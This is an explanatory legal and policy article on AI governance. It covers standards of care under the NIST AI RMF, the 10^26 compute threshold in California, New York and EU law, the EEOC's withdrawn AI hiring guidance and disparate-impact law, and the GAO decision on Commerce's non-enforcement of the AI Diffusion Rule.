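A framework can affect a court case even if no statute mentions it. In a negligence case, the injured person must show that the defendant failed to take reasonable care, and courts often let both sides use industry standards as evidence. Fryc quotes a South Carolina court, which in *Elledge v. Richland/Lexington School District Five* (2000) called such standards "often highly probative when defining a standard of care". In *Cook v. Royal Caribbean Cruises* (2012), a federal court in Florida held that advisory guidelines are admissible, though "not conclusive".

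In an AI case, an expert might testify that the AI RMF recommends testing a system under realistic conditions and that the defendant did not do so. The jury could treat this as a sign of carelessness. A defendant that had run the tests could present them as evidence of care, but the jury could still find against it.

Fryc goes further and writes that courts already use frameworks like the AI RMF to define the standard of care. But the rulings he cites on industry standards all predate the framework's release in 2023, so they do not show that courts have used the AI RMF this way. His claim is reasonable as a prediction, since courts have treated other voluntary standards this way for years. It is also uncertain how courts will handle claims that an AI system is a defective product, which do not require proof of carelessness. Most states allow evidence of industry standards in product cases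 of this kind, but a minority do not.

In a negligence case, the relevant edition would normally be the one available when the defendant acted, because courts compare the defendant's conduct with what a reasonable person would have done at the time. If a company released a system in 2025 and went to trial in 2028, version 1.0 would be relevant to the decision to release. But if the company was still running the system in 2028, the injured person could use a newer edition to argue that the company should have changed the system after releasing it. Even a public draft might be relevant if it contained a warning about the hazard that caused the injury.

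An old edition can also help the person suing. Suppose NIST removes a recommendation for political reasons and a company then stops following it. An expert could still cite version 1.0 as evidence of good practice, and the company could reply that NIST has dropped the recommendation. The jury would then have to consider why NIST made the change. That reason would not matter under a statute that refers to the latest version. Negligence law is more flexible, but it leaves companies less certain about what they have to do.

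Following the right edition may not be enough if a company knows about a danger the edition misses. Several of the cases Fryc cites concern punitive damages, which courts award to punish especially bad conduct. In *General Motors v. Moseley*, the manufacturer had followed industry standards but resisted safer designs for economic reasons. In *Flax v. DaimlerChrysler*, the company had met the standards but failed to warn people about a remaining risk it knew of. An AI developer that knows a recommended test no longer detects a serious hazard would be in a similar position, even if the current AI RMF still included the test.

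## Why do thresholds and definitions outlive the documents they came from?

California's SB 53 and New York's RAISE Act both use the compute threshold of 10^26 operations from President Biden's Executive Order 14110. Trump had revoked the order months before either legislature voted. The revocation does not affect either act because legislators copied the number into their own definitions instead of referring to the order.

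A state that copies a number into its own statute gains control over it, because federal officials can't change it there. By contrast, they could have weakened Colorado's 2024 act by revising the AI RMF. But a state may copy the number without the original's exceptions or plans for updating it.

### How 10^26 spread

Biden's order set a temporary threshold of 10^26 operations, which applied until the Commerce Department defined which models developers had to report. The department was also to keep that definition up to date. The order set a lower threshold, 10^23 operations, for models trained mainly on biological sequence data such as DNA.

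| Measure | Compute threshold | Other tests | Status |
|---|---|---|---|
| Executive Order 14110 (2023) | 10^26 | 10^23 for biological models | Revoked in January 2025 |
| California SB 1047 (2024) | 10^26 | Training cost above $100 million | Vetoed |
| RAISE Act as first passed (2025) | 10^26 | Computing cost above $100 million, with a separate rule for some smaller models | Amended before taking effect |
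| California SB 53 (2025) | 10^26 | Revenue above $500 million for most duties | In force |
| RAISE Act, final version (2026) | 10^26 | Same definition of a covered model as California | Takes effect January 1, 2027 |
| EU AI Act (2024) | 10^25 | The European Commission can add models below the threshold | In force |

Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed SB 1047 in September 2024, objecting that a law covering only the largest and most expensive models "could give the public a false sense of security" (quoted in California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection, 2025). He wrote that smaller, specialized models might prove as dangerous or more so. A year later he signed SB 53, which has the same compute threshold and no lower one for specialized models. But SB 53 mostly requires developers to publish information, so a badly chosen threshold does less harm than it would have under SB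 1047.

New York's original bill combined a threshold of 10^26 operations with a cost test, according to the New York State Senate's text. The final version adopted California's definition of a covered model, according to MultiState's *New York Finalizes AI Safety Law After Last-Minute Negotiations (RAISE Act)*. Both states also kept the phrase "integer or floating-point operations" from Biden's order.

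Illinois followed in July 2026. Dougherty (2026) reported in *Pritzker signs landmark AI regulation bill that aims to mitigate risks* that the state's new law mirrors those of California and New York and applies to models trained with "massive computing power". A proposed ballot measure, the California Attorney General's *California AI Accountability and Worker Protection Act*, also uses 10^26 as one of several tests for which companies to cover. Unlike SB 53, it lets a commission adjust the figure.

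### What reasons did legislators give?

The California committee's analysis says that SB 53 "draws inspiration" from SB 1047, the EU AI Act and the report of an expert group that Newsom set up after his veto. It does not explain why legislators chose a threshold of 10^26. The EU's threshold is ten times lower, and the expert group did not recommend a figure.

*The California Report on Frontier AI Policy* (2025), the group's final report, mentions 10^26 only as an example. It concludes that thresholds based on training compute "should not be used alone" and may work best, if lawmakers use them at all, as an inexpensive first filter to find models that deserve a closer look.

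SB 53 partly follows this advice by adding a revenue test. Most of the law's requirements apply only when a developer exceeds both thresholds (Carnegie Endowment, 2025). But the expert group had also cautioned against using customary measures of company size, because small companies such as China's DeepSeek can build influential models. Under SB 53, a developer with a powerful model and $300 million in revenue must report serious safety incidents, but it has to publish only a short report with basic facts, such as the model's release date and intended uses.

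In describing SB 1047, the committee's analysis wrongly defines FLOP as floating-point operations "per second", which would make 10^26 a speed. The threshold is a total number of operations, which a group of computers performing 10^20 operations per second would reach in about 12 days. The bill has the correct unit, so the error had no legal effect, but it suggests that the number received little technical scrutiny.

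In July 2025, *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI* (2025) described the 10^26 threshold as having "emerged as a standard for additional scrutiny". A shared threshold is useful because a developer operating in several states can do one calculation for all of them. But its spread is weak evidence that it identifies the right models, because the states copied the number from the same source and from each other.

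### What does 10^26 measure?

Developers can estimate training compute by multiplying the number of parameters by the number of training tokens, then by 6. Parameters are the adjustable numbers inside a model, and tokens are the short pieces of text, often parts of words, that it processes. For each token, the computer performs about two operations per parameter to make a prediction and about four more to work out how to adjust the parameters.

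For a model with one trillion parameters and 17 trillion training tokens, the sum is:

6 × (1 × 10^12) × (1.7 × 10^13) = 1.02 × 10^26

That is just above the threshold in California and New York. A model with half as many parameters would reach the same total with twice as many tokens.

Some models are "sparse", meaning they use only some of their parameters for each token. If the trillion-parameter model used 100 billion per token, it would be just as large, but training it would take only about 1.02 × 10^25 operations, far below the American threshold and barely above the European one.

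The AI Act presumes that a general-purpose model trained with more than 10^25 operations poses "systemic risk", which brings extra duties for its developer. A model trained with 3 × 10^25 operations is therefore above the EU's threshold but below those in California and New York. The threshold is also less decisive in the EU, where a developer can argue that its model doesn't pose such a risk, and the Commission can designate a model that falls below the threshold. According to *The California Report on Frontier AI Policy*, the Commission can consider factors such as test results, dataset size and number of users. A scientific panel can also alert it to risky models below the threshold.

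### What does the number miss?

The rule of six covers the first stage of training, in which a model learns from a large body of text. Developers then fine-tune the model on selected examples and use reinforcement learning, which rewards it for good answers. The state laws also count this later work. The definition on the California Department of Technology's *Transparency in Frontier AI Act* page includes fine-tuning, reinforcement learning and other "material modifications". A model that used 8 × 10^25 operations in its first stage and 3 × 10^25 in reinforcement learning would therefore cross the threshold, with a total of 1.1 × 10^26.

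California's law is weaker when a second company does the later training. A company counts as a "frontier developer" only if it has itself used, or intends to use, enough computing power to meet the threshold. A company that downloads someone else's model and removes its safeguards with a little extra training probably falls outside the definition.

Distillation, in which a developer uses a large model's outputs to train a smaller one with similar abilities, creates another gap because the smaller model may need far less computation. New York's original bill covered such models if they came from a frontier model and cost more than $5 million in computing, according to A&O Shearman's *New York enacts Responsible AI Safety and Education Act*. Legislators passed that rule, but the final negotiations removed it, and New York adopted California's definition, which has no equivalent.

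The threshold also ignores inference, the computation a model does when it is used. A model can often solve harder problems if it works through more steps or makes many attempts. *Beyond Training* (2026) compared existing compute thresholds and found that none imposes a duty based on inference. It suggests that a capability which would normally take 10^26 training operations might need only 10^24 if the developer used enough computation for inference. Such a model would be below both the European and American thresholds. The figures are illustrative and do not show how often this happens.

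*Beyond Training* also cites earlier work by Pistillo and Villalobos, who identified three other ways to build a highly capable model while staying under a threshold. A developer can fine-tune a smaller model, reuse parts of existing models, or enlarge one it already has.

*Meek Models Shall Inherit the Earth* (2025) uses a mathematical model in which each increase in computation brings a smaller improvement, so cheap AI models gradually catch up with expensive ones. If so, a compute threshold would become less and less useful for separating dangerous models from harmless ones. This conclusion depends on how quickly returns diminish for the abilities that matter, because a small overall lead could still include a large lead in designing weapons or attacking computer systems.

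These arguments show how the threshold could fail, but not how often it does. Researchers could measure this by giving models above and below 10^26 training operations the same tests of dangerous abilities. If many models below the threshold scored as high as those above it, legislators would have good reason to change the number or use a different measure.

### Why keep a compute threshold at all?

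The main advantage of thresholds based on training compute is that developers can calculate the compute before they begin. A company planning a model knows roughly how many parameters and tokens it will use, so it can tell whether the law will apply. Test results are available only after training, and a model's effects on society only after release, which is too late for rules about how to train a model safely.

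Compute is also easier to measure than risk. Experts broadly agree on how to count operations but often disagree about which safety tests to trust. Outsiders may be able to check a developer's figure if they operate or monitor the computers it used. Without such checks, a developer could decide that the law doesn't cover it. *The California Report on Frontier AI Policy* warns of this problem in an earlier New York AI law, under which companies judged for themselves whether they were covered.

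A high threshold also spares most companies any work. *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI* argues that only a few companies can do training runs this large, and only once or twice a year.

Experts who commented on a draft of the California report disagreed about how useful compute thresholds are, but all who discussed them acknowledged serious flaws. The Institute for Law & AI's *Draft Report of the Joint California Policy Working Group* (2025) defended thresholds while warning that fixed numbers are especially likely to become obsolete.

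These advantages justify measuring compute, but they don't justify any particular threshold, since 10^25 or 10^27 would be just as easy to apply. Keeping the same number for several years helps developers plan, though legislators could provide much of that benefit by announcing changes a year or two ahead.

### Should the threshold go up or down?

A fixed compute threshold can become outdated in two opposite ways. As developers spend more on training, it covers more models, including some that are no longer especially advanced. It may also miss dangerous models, because better training methods let developers reach the same ability with less computation.

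The California committee's analysis cites a projection that some models in 2026 would use about 100 times as much computation as models in 2023, rising to 10,000 times by 2030. At that rate, a developer that used 10^25 operations in 2023 would use 10^27 in 2026 and 10^29 in 2030. In October 2025, outside analysts cited by the Carnegie Endowment estimated that only a few models exceeded 10^26, but that number should grow quickly if the projection is right. The committee also expected that the computation needed for a model capable of catastrophic harm "may decrease".

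Whether to raise or lower the number therefore depends on its purpose. A threshold meant to identify the most advanced models should rise over time, while one meant to catch every model that could help cause a catastrophe should probably fall. SB 53 requires officials to keep the definition focused on models "at the frontier", which points toward a higher number. But the legislature acknowledged that models from smaller companies or behind the frontier may pose significant catastrophic risk in the future, and that "additional legislation may be needed", according to the copy of the text in AGORA's *California SB 53* (2025).

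For now, setting the threshold too low is probably a less serious mistake in California than setting it too high. Some developers would publish reports that nobody needs, but with too high a threshold, the state may learn nothing about a dangerous model until it causes harm. This would change if legislators attached expensive duties to the same threshold.

### Who can change the number?

SB 1047 would have let a state agency change the definition of a covered model by regulation. If the agency had not acted by January 1, 2027, the original definition would have stayed in force until the agency changed it, according to AGORA's *Safe and Secure Innovation for Frontier AI Act (SB 1047)*. The bill would have adjusted its dollar amounts for inflation every year, but it had no automatic adjustment for compute. One would have been harder to design because no official index tracks progress in AI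 training.

An earlier version of SB 53 gave the attorney general similar power. Legislators removed it in September 2025, in amendments intended to answer the bill's opponents. Instead, the California Department of Technology must recommend each year whether to update the definitions. It can recommend replacing the compute test, but only the legislature can make the change.

The department must publish its first recommendations by January 1, 2027, and it accepted public comments until June 1, 2026. As of August 2026, the State of California's official schedule, *Report Section 22757.14 of the Business and Professions Code*, listed no completed report, so the department's advice had not yet affected the threshold.

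SB 53 may also lead the department to keep a compute test. The department must consider whether developers can tell in advance if the law covers them, how simple the decision is, and whether outsiders can verify it. The expert group highlighted the same three considerations, and a compute test does well on the first two. A test of dangerous abilities might identify risky models more accurately, but developers couldn't know the result before training. The department must also align its definition with any federal one that fits the purposes of the act. If Congress copied the 10^26 threshold from the states, California would have a new reason to keep it.

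*Trust but Verify* (Singer, Bateman and colleagues, 2026) still lists which companies to cover among the choices California has to make. State officials have since recommended baseline standards that all AI companies would have to follow, according to the Governor of California's *Governor Newsom’s nation-leading AI safety framework is getting even stronger* (2026). If the legislature adopted them, the compute threshold might matter less, depending on how legislators defined an AI company.

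The European Commission has more direct power. Article 51 of the AI Act requires it to amend the 10^25 threshold when necessary to reflect the state of the art, for example because of better algorithms or more efficient hardware. It does this through a delegated act, a measure it adopts under powers granted by legislation. The European Parliament or the Council can block the act, but they don't have to pass a new law. The Commission does not appear to have changed the number, since *Explaining frontier model* (Rijo, 2026) still gave the EU threshold as 10^25 in October.

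In both places, the old number stays in force if nobody acts. Legislators could make a threshold expire after, say, three years unless they renewed it, but if they missed the deadline, no model would be covered. They could instead define a covered model as one trained with at least a tenth as much computation as the largest known model. That threshold would rise as the largest models grew, but developers could no longer be sure in advance whether the law applied to them, because that would depend on what their competitors did.

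### The OECD's definition of AI

Definitions can persist in the same way as numbers. In 2019 the OECD defined an AI system as a machine-based system that can, "for a given set of human-defined objectives ..." influencing real or virtual environments. Its revised definition of November 2023 covers systems with "explicit or implicit objectives" that infer from their input how to generate outputs, and adds "content" to the list of outputs. It therefore better fits generative AI and systems whose objectives nobody has stated directly.

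The US Congress had already copied most of the OECD's 2019 wording into the National Artificial Intelligence Initiative Act of 2020, and the OECD's revision did not change that statute. Biden used the statutory definition in Executive Order 14110, about a week before the OECD revised its own. Trump, whose AI policy was very different, used it again in Executive Order 14179 in January 2025, more than a year after the revision. Neither president made a legal mistake, because both orders referred to the statute and Congress had not changed it.

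Later laws generally follow the newer wording. The EU AI Act stays close to the 2023 definition. SB 53 also refers to "explicit or implicit objectives" and to inferring how to generate outputs, but it leaves out the list of output types. Leaving out the list may help the definition last longer, since legislators won't have to add a new type of output whenever the technology changes.

The older definition probably still covers most generative AI. A language model writes by repeatedly predicting the next token, so a court would probably reject a company's argument that an essay is not a prediction, recommendation or decision. It would probably also reject the argument that the system has no "human-defined objectives", because the company's engineers chose what to reward during training. Judges can often apply old definitions to new technology in this way, but they can't lower a numerical threshold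 from 10^26 to 10^25 through interpretation.

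## Does guidance lose its force when an agency takes it down?

The 10^26 threshold stayed in use after Biden's order ended because state legislators had written it into their own laws. Federal guidance on AI in hiring had no such protection when two agencies removed it from their websites in January 2025. But the guidance had never been binding, and the statutes it explained are still in force. Employers still have the same duties under those statutes but less official help in understanding them.

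### What the agencies removed

The Equal Employment Opportunity Commission (EEOC), which enforces federal laws against job discrimination, took down its AI documents on January 27, 2025. The Labor Department had withdrawn a guide to best practices the week before, as Cullen (2025) reported along with the EEOC's removal in *AI Guidance About-Face Shouldn't Alter Employers' Approach*. Cooley's *Gone but Not Forgotten* lists the main documents that were removed.

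| Agency | Document | Main point |
|---|---|---|
| EEOC | Disability guidance, May 2022 | AI tools may unlawfully screen out people with disabilities or ask improper questions about their health |
| EEOC | Title VII guidance, May 2023 | Employers should check whether AI tools disadvantage any protected group |
| EEOC | Fact sheet on wearable devices, December 2024 | Tracking a worker's heart rate or fatigue could violate disability law |
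| Labor Department | Bulletin for its field staff, April 2024 | AI can lead employers to break laws on pay, family leave and lie-detector tests |
| Labor Department | Guidance for federal contractors, April 2024 | Contractors need to monitor AI systems for harm to protected groups |
| Labor Department | Best practices, October 2024 | Employers should use AI to benefit workers and handle their data responsibly |

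The EEOC's *Select Issues* (May 2023) dealt with "disparate impact" under Title VII of the Civil Rights Act of 1964, which prohibits job discrimination based on race, color, religion, sex or national origin. Disparate impact occurs when a neutral hiring test excludes one group much more often than another. Employers can look for it by comparing selection rates, the share of each group's applicants who advance. In the EEOC's example, a personality test scored by an algorithm passes 48 of 80 white applicants (60%) and 12 of 40 Black applicants (30%). The second rate is half the first, and under the "four-fifths rule" a ratio below 80% suggests a substantial difference.

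The EEOC called the four-fifths rule a rule of thumb and warned that a tool could pass it and still be unlawful. If an AI tool screens 10,000 men and 10,000 women and advances 50% of the men and 45% of the women, the ratio is 90%. The tool passes because the ratio is above 80%, but the gap is about seven times as large as chance would typically produce. With only ten applicants of each sex, a tool that advanced five men and three women would fail at 60%, although the difference could easily be due to chance. The EEOC therefore suggested asking vendors whether they relied on the four-fifths rule or on a test of statistical significance.

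The document also warned employers that they could be liable for a tool a vendor had designed, even if the vendor had wrongly assured them it was fair. Because developers often produce several versions of an algorithm that work about equally well, an employer might be liable for rejecting a less discriminatory one.

### Were the documents rescinded?

The EEOC removed the documents because Trump had revoked Biden's orders on AI, including Executive Order 14110, according to TechTarget's *Trump actions could undermine EEOC AI bias efforts*. A spokesperson said the agency was reviewing them. The EEOC does not appear to have announced the result of that review or formally rescinded the documents. Still, Cullen called the guidance "now-rescinded" a day after the agency removed it, and Husch Blackwell's *AI and Workplace Discrimination* described an "effective" rescission.

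The EEOC's explanation doesn't fit the dates very well. It published its disability guidance in May 2022 and its Title VII guidance in May 2023, but Biden did not sign Executive Order 14110 until October 2023. Trump told officials to review actions taken under that order, and those actions could not have included either document. The EEOC may have wanted its guidance to match the new policy anyway, but Trump's instruction did not require it to take them down.

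The EEOC had an established process for rescinding documents, described in a July 2024 copy of its page *Rescinded and Vacated Regulations, Guidance and Technical Assistance*. Only another vote can rescind guidance that the commissioners adopted by vote. The chair can, after notifying the commissioners, withdraw "technical assistance" that they never voted on. The page listed dozens of rescinded documents, usually with a date and a reason. In November 2019, for example, the EEOC rescinded a disability guide for restaurants partly because Congress had since broadened the definition of disability.

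The AI guidance documents on Title VII and disability were easy to remove because they were technical assistance. The EEOC's guidance on workplace harassment, which the commissioners had approved by vote in 2024, lasted much longer, even though the new chair, Andrea Lucas, had voted against it. In May 2025 a federal court in Texas struck down the parts on sexual orientation and gender identity. DLA Piper's *Federal* explains that the EEOC had too few commissioners to hold a vote, so it labeled and shaded those parts on its website. The commissioners rescinded the whole document on January 22, 2026, according to Michigan Public (2026). Commissioner Kalpana Kotagal objected that the public should have had a chance to comment first, HR Dive reported.

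For months, readers of the harassment guidance could see which parts a court had rejected, while people looking for the AI guidance found error messages. The National Law Review's *The Federal Government Quietly Removed Its AI Hiring Guidance* (2026) reports that on March 21, 2026, one page on AI and disability was still online, but its links to the detailed guidance were broken.

### What the law still requires

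Title VII still covers disparate impact. The Supreme Court recognized such claims in 1971, and Congress amended the statute in 1991 to set out how they work:

1. The worker must show that a particular practice, such as an AI screening tool, causes a disparate impact.
2. The employer must then show that the practice is "job related for the position in question and consistent with business necessity".
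3. If the employer succeeds, the worker can still win by showing that it refused to adopt an equally effective alternative with less impact.

Enforcement has changed far more than the statute. Trump's Executive Order 14281 of April 2025 directed agencies to stop pursuing disparate-impact cases. On September 15, 2025, the EEOC told its field offices to close their investigations of disparate-impact complaints by the end of the month, according to Seyfarth Shaw's *EEOC-Initiated Litigation* (2026). Workers whose complaints rested only on disparate impact received letters allowing them to sue on their own. One of them, a former Amazon delivery driver, sued the EEOC for closing her case.

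The EEOC took down the AI documents three months before this order, as part of Trump's change in AI policy. The removal was therefore not a judgment that the documents had misread Title VII. Seyfarth Shaw wrongly places the removal after the order.

In June 2026, the Justice Department's Office of Legal Counsel, which advises the executive branch on the law, concluded that the EEOC's general approach was unconstitutional because the agency's interpretations pushed employers to make decisions based on race. In its opinion, *Constitutionality of Disparate-Impact Liability Under Title VII* (2026), the office said that a disparate impact should lead to liability only when it strongly suggests intentional discrimination.

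The difference could decide a case against a company that uses AI to score warehouse applicants' enthusiasm from video interviews, if the scores exclude many more applicants from one ethnic group than from others. Under the EEOC's 2023 guidance, the company would have to show that the score reflects skills needed for warehouse work. The Office of Legal Counsel would presume the score is job-related and require only that it be "rational, convenient, or helpful" for a valid business purpose.

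This opinion doesn't bind courts either. Crowell & Moring's *DOJ Guidance Backs Away From Disparate Impact Liability* (2026) notes that it lacks "the force and effect of law". Christopher Patrick, an employment lawyer quoted by SHRM, an association of human resources professionals, said that workers can still bring disparate-impact claims and that courts continue to cite the Uniform Guidelines on Employee Selection Procedures. Four federal agencies adopted those guidelines in 1978, and the EEOC took the four-fifths rule from them.

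The EEOC may soon rescind its interpretive parts of the Uniform Guidelines too. It planned to do so in November 2026, with effect from January 2027, according to the National Law Review. By October it had sent the proposal to the White House for review, as Law360's *EEOC Poised To Withdraw Disparate Impact Guidance* reported, but no final rule appears to have followed by early December. The EEOC has said that its action would not affect how the other agencies apply the guidelines, so an employer could find the four-fifths rule rescinded at one agency and still in use at another.

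### The EEOC's rule on citing rescinded guidance

An EEOC regulation, 29 CFR 1695.9, forbids the agency to "cite, use, or rely on" rescinded guidance, except as evidence of what happened in the past. The EEOC adopted the rule in the Federal Register (2020) to carry out an executive order from Trump's first term, which said that people should have "fair notice of their obligations". Biden revoked that order in January 2021, but eCFR's *Title 29* showed the rule still in force on June 16, 2026.

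The rule covers technical assistance as well as guidance the commissioners voted on. The same regulations let the chair alone approve a guidance document that is "simply providing technical assistance", and require documents issued without a vote to carry a code. The Title VII document has that code in its number, EEOC-NVTA-2023-2.

It is less clear whether the rule applies to a document that the EEOC merely took offline, because the regulations don't define "rescinded". The most natural reading is that it doesn't, since deleting a web page may not reflect a decision to rescind the document. But another provision, section 1695.8, requires the EEOC to keep all current guidance on its website. So either the EEOC no longer considers the AI documents current and hasn't formally announced this, or it is breaking its own rule. No one can sue to settle the question, because the regulations create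 no rights that outsiders can enforce.

The rule restricts only the EEOC. A court, a state agency or an employer can still cite a rescinded document. When the EEOC adopted the rule, it acknowledged that courts could still find its guidance persuasive. Under *Skidmore v. Swift*, a 1944 Supreme Court decision, that depends partly on how well the agency reasoned and whether its position has been consistent. A judge could therefore accept the 2023 document's reasoning, but the government's later change of position would count against it.

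### The good-faith defense

Some EEOC documents give employers a legal defense as well as persuasive support. Under Title VII, an employer defeats a claim if it proves that it acted in good faith on a "written interpretation or opinion of the Commission", even if the EEOC later rescinded the document or a court later found it invalid.

Only three kinds of document qualify under 29 CFR 1601.93: opinion letters that the Commission has approved, items published in the Federal Register and specifically designated as its opinions, and certain findings that there is no reasonable cause to believe a complaint. The AI guidance was none of these. It was technical assistance, which the commissioners do not vote on or otherwise approve, as the law firm Littler pointed out when the Title VII document appeared. An employer that followed the document exactly never had this defense, so it lost no legal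 protection when the EEOC took the page down.

The EEOC's 1979 guidelines on affirmative action did qualify. They described when employers could voluntarily act to correct past discrimination or a workforce imbalance, and they supported a good-faith defense for employers that did so (Djuric, *US federal*, 2026). The EEOC rescinded them on June 29, 2026, effective July 6. According to Venable's *EEOC Rescinds Affirmative Action Guidelines* (2026), employers can no longer use them as a defense. That is correct for decisions made since the rescission, but the statute still protects an employer that properly relied on the guidelines in, say, 2025. The date of withdrawal therefore has a direct legal effect, which it did not have for the AI guidance.

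### Who still uses the AI guidance?

Rules that resemble the removed guidance are easier to find than rules that cite it. The National Law Review describes four states as writing their own versions, but it identifies no state law that refers to the EEOC's document. The governors of Colorado and Illinois also signed their laws in 2024, before the removal, and Colorado has since replaced its act.

The two later measures treat disparate impact in opposite ways. California's regulations, in force since October 2025, prohibit AI hiring tools with an unjustified disparate impact and make evidence of testing for bias relevant in discrimination claims. They also go further than the EEOC's guidance, which warned employers about their own liability for a vendor's tool, because in California the vendor may be liable too. Texas's law requires proof of intent and specifies that a disparate impact is not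 enough by itself. California's rules probably resemble the EEOC's guidance because both apply a legal doctrine that is more than fifty years old.

The main court case on AI hiring is similarly weak evidence that people still rely on the document. In *Mobley v. Workday*, a job applicant alleges that Workday's screening software rejected him because of his race, age and disability. The EEOC filed a brief supporting his legal theories in April 2024, nine months before it removed the guidance. The EEOC's regulations do not count court filings as guidance, so taking down the web pages did not withdraw the brief. In May 2025 the court provisionally allowed applicants aged 40 and over to proceed together under a separate age discrimination law, which the Title VII document did not cover. The case shows that companies can still face large lawsuits over hiring software when the EEOC takes no action.

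The evidence is clearer that lawyers still recommend the document and that others keep it available. Adam Forman, a lawyer who advises employers, told Cullen that employers should continue to consult the withdrawn guidance because it still had value for complying with existing law. The NAACP Legal Defense Fund hosts EEOC text saved from the agency's website in August 2024. J. J. Keller's *EEOC* (2024), part of a commercial library for compliance staff, also reproduces the document. These examples don't show how many employers use it. A survey to find out would have to examine companies' hiring policies, which they rarely publish.

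### The Blueprint for an AI Bill of Rights

The *Blueprint for an AI Bill of Rights* also disappeared from the White House website in January 2025. Published in October 2022, it set out five principles: safe and effective systems, protection from algorithmic discrimination, data privacy, notice and explanation, and a human alternative to automated decisions. The Blueprint had no legal force, but a 2023 legal commentary on JD Supra listed it with the EEOC's guidance as information that could help companies avoid enforcement actions.

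Each new administration replaces the White House website, so the Blueprint for an AI Bill of Rights would have disappeared from the site whatever Trump's staff thought of it. The revocation of Executive Order 14110 did not cancel the Blueprint either, which was published a year before the order. A writer can still cite the Blueprint for its principles or as a record of Biden's policy, but not as the position of the current White House.

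The Blueprint's influence on later bills is poorly documented. A bill that requires companies to tell people when AI makes a decision about them might have taken the idea from the Blueprint, from privacy law or from another state. Only an explicit citation or drafting records would show the source. A citation would count as continued use only if it was made after January 20, 2025.

### Is it misleading to cite withdrawn guidance?

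Many employment lawyers regard the removal as legally unimportant. Pauline Kim, a law professor who had testified before the EEOC on AI, told TechTarget that the guidance did not change the law and only tried to explain how existing doctrine applied. The EEOC had made much the same point in the document, describing its contents as "not new policy". Removing the guidance soon after Trump took office therefore did not make it less accurate.

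The opposing view is that guidance easily turns into law that nobody enacted. Attorney General Pam Bondi warned of this in the Department of Justice's *Reinstating the Prohibition on Improper Guidance Documents* (2025), which calls guidance unlawful if it skips the required procedure but purports to directly affect people's rights and obligations. Withdrawn guidance is an even worse basis for a demand, because the agency no longer endorses it and an employer may have no reason to know it exists.

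This objection is strongest when an agency withdraws guidance because the law has changed. In 1997 the EEOC issued a policy statement against agreements that require workers to take discrimination claims to arbitration instead of court. The Supreme Court ruled in 2001 that such agreements were generally enforceable, but the EEOC did not rescind its statement until December 2019. Anyone who relied on it during those 18 years could have been badly misled, even though it was still official guidance.

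The AI documents were different when they came down, because neither Congress nor the Supreme Court had changed the relevant law. But since the June 2026 opinion, it has become harder to claim that they describe unchanged law. The statute's wording is the same, but the government now disputes its meaning. A writer who cites the 2023 document on business necessity should mention that disagreement, which the courts may eventually resolve either way.

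Fair notice is also a reason to keep explaining the old guidance. Employers need to know what the EEOC will investigate, and the document is now seriously out of date on that. They also need to know what applicants can sue them for, and the EEOC's silence doesn't help with that. Matt Scherer of the Center for Democracy and Technology, who used to represent employers, told Cullen that businesses look to informal guidance when courts have not yet addressed an issue. An employer that took the removal to mean biased software was now legal could face an expensive lawsuit.

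Whether a citation is accurate therefore depends on what it is meant to support.

| Claim in a policy written in December 2026 | Does the 2023 document support it? |
|---|---|
| The EEOC recommended checking AI tools for disparate impact in 2023 | Yes |
| A ratio of selection rates below 80% is a warning sign | Yes, as a rule of thumb, though the Uniform Guidelines are the better source while they remain in force |
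| Title VII covers disparate impact | Yes, but the statute is the better source |
| Employers must prove that a tool measures skills needed for the job | Only as one side of a legal dispute |
| The EEOC will investigate a tool because of its disparate impact | No |
| Following the document protects an employer from liability | No, and it never did |

An employer can avoid most of these problems by stating the document's status and giving its own reason for following the advice. For example, its policy could say that it compares selection rates every quarter because applicants can still sue over disparate impact, and that its method comes from guidance the EEOC issued in May 2023 and removed in January 2025. A policy that says "the EEOC requires quarterly testing" would be wrong, because the EEOC did not require it even in 2023.

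## What happens when the replacement is late or incomplete?

The EEOC took down its AI guidance without replacing it. The Commerce Department took eighteen months to replace a rule on chip exports, and the old rule stayed in the regulations all that time. The federal bank regulators replaced their guidance on models in one step, but the new guidance left out generative AI.

### The AI Diffusion Rule

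The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), the Commerce Department agency that controls exports, published the AI Diffusion Rule on January 15, 2025, five days before Biden left office. The rule set up a worldwide licensing system for advanced chips and a new control on exports of certain model weights, the numbers a model learns in training. It also created several exemptions from licensing. Exporters had until May 15 to comply with most of the rule and until January 2026 for the rest.

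On May 13, two days before the first deadline, Commerce issued a press release calling the rule "ill-conceived and counterproductive" and saying it had told its staff not to enforce it. Commerce therefore never enforced the rule's main requirements.

In the PDF of its press release, dated May 12, Commerce wrote that it had "initiated" a rescission, but on the web page, dated May 13, it wrote that it had "announced" one. A reader could easily take an announced rescission for a finished one. Commerce later explained that it had only started the process and that the rule would stay in the Code of Federal Regulations, the official collection of federal rules, until the process was finished.

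### What the GAO decided

In November 2025 Senator Elizabeth Warren asked the Government Accountability Office (GAO), which audits the executive branch for Congress, whether Commerce's announcement was itself a rule. Under the Congressional Review Act of 1996, an agency must send each new rule to both houses of Congress and the head of the GAO before it can take effect, and Congress can then use a fast procedure to cancel it. Commerce had not sent the press release to Congress or the GAO.

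GAO published *U.S. Department of Commerce, Bureau of Industry and Security* (decision B-337935) on May 12, 2026, exactly one year after the date on the PDF. GAO treated the planned rescission and the refusal to enforce as separate actions.

The planned rescission was not yet a rule, because Commerce still had to complete the steps for changing a regulation. The GAO had reasoned the same way in 2024 about a draft NIST guidance document that was still open for comment. Commerce's refusal to enforce was a rule because it was final. It applied to every exporter from that day on, and Commerce had not presented it as a draft or asked for comments.

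Commerce objected that the press release was not a "final agency action", citing a test that courts use to decide when someone can sue an agency. The GAO answered that this test has no bearing on what an agency must report to Congress.

Commerce also argued that it was only using its discretion over enforcement. The Act exempts an agency's internal procedures, but only if they don't substantially affect the rights or obligations of outsiders. Commerce had told the GAO that its decision would have a "significant positive impact on the marketplace and third parties", which made this argument hard to sustain.

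The GAO contrasted this case with a twelve-month grace period that the Education Department gave student borrowers. Borrowers who missed payments during those months avoided the usual penalties, but they still owed the money and interest kept accruing. The department had changed only when it would enforce the duty to pay, whereas Commerce had set aside a whole system of licenses and exemptions with no date for restoring it.

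This is a sensible distinction, but the decision had little practical effect. The GAO can't order Commerce to enforce a rule. Congress could have canceled the non-enforcement policy only with Trump's signature or enough votes to override his veto.

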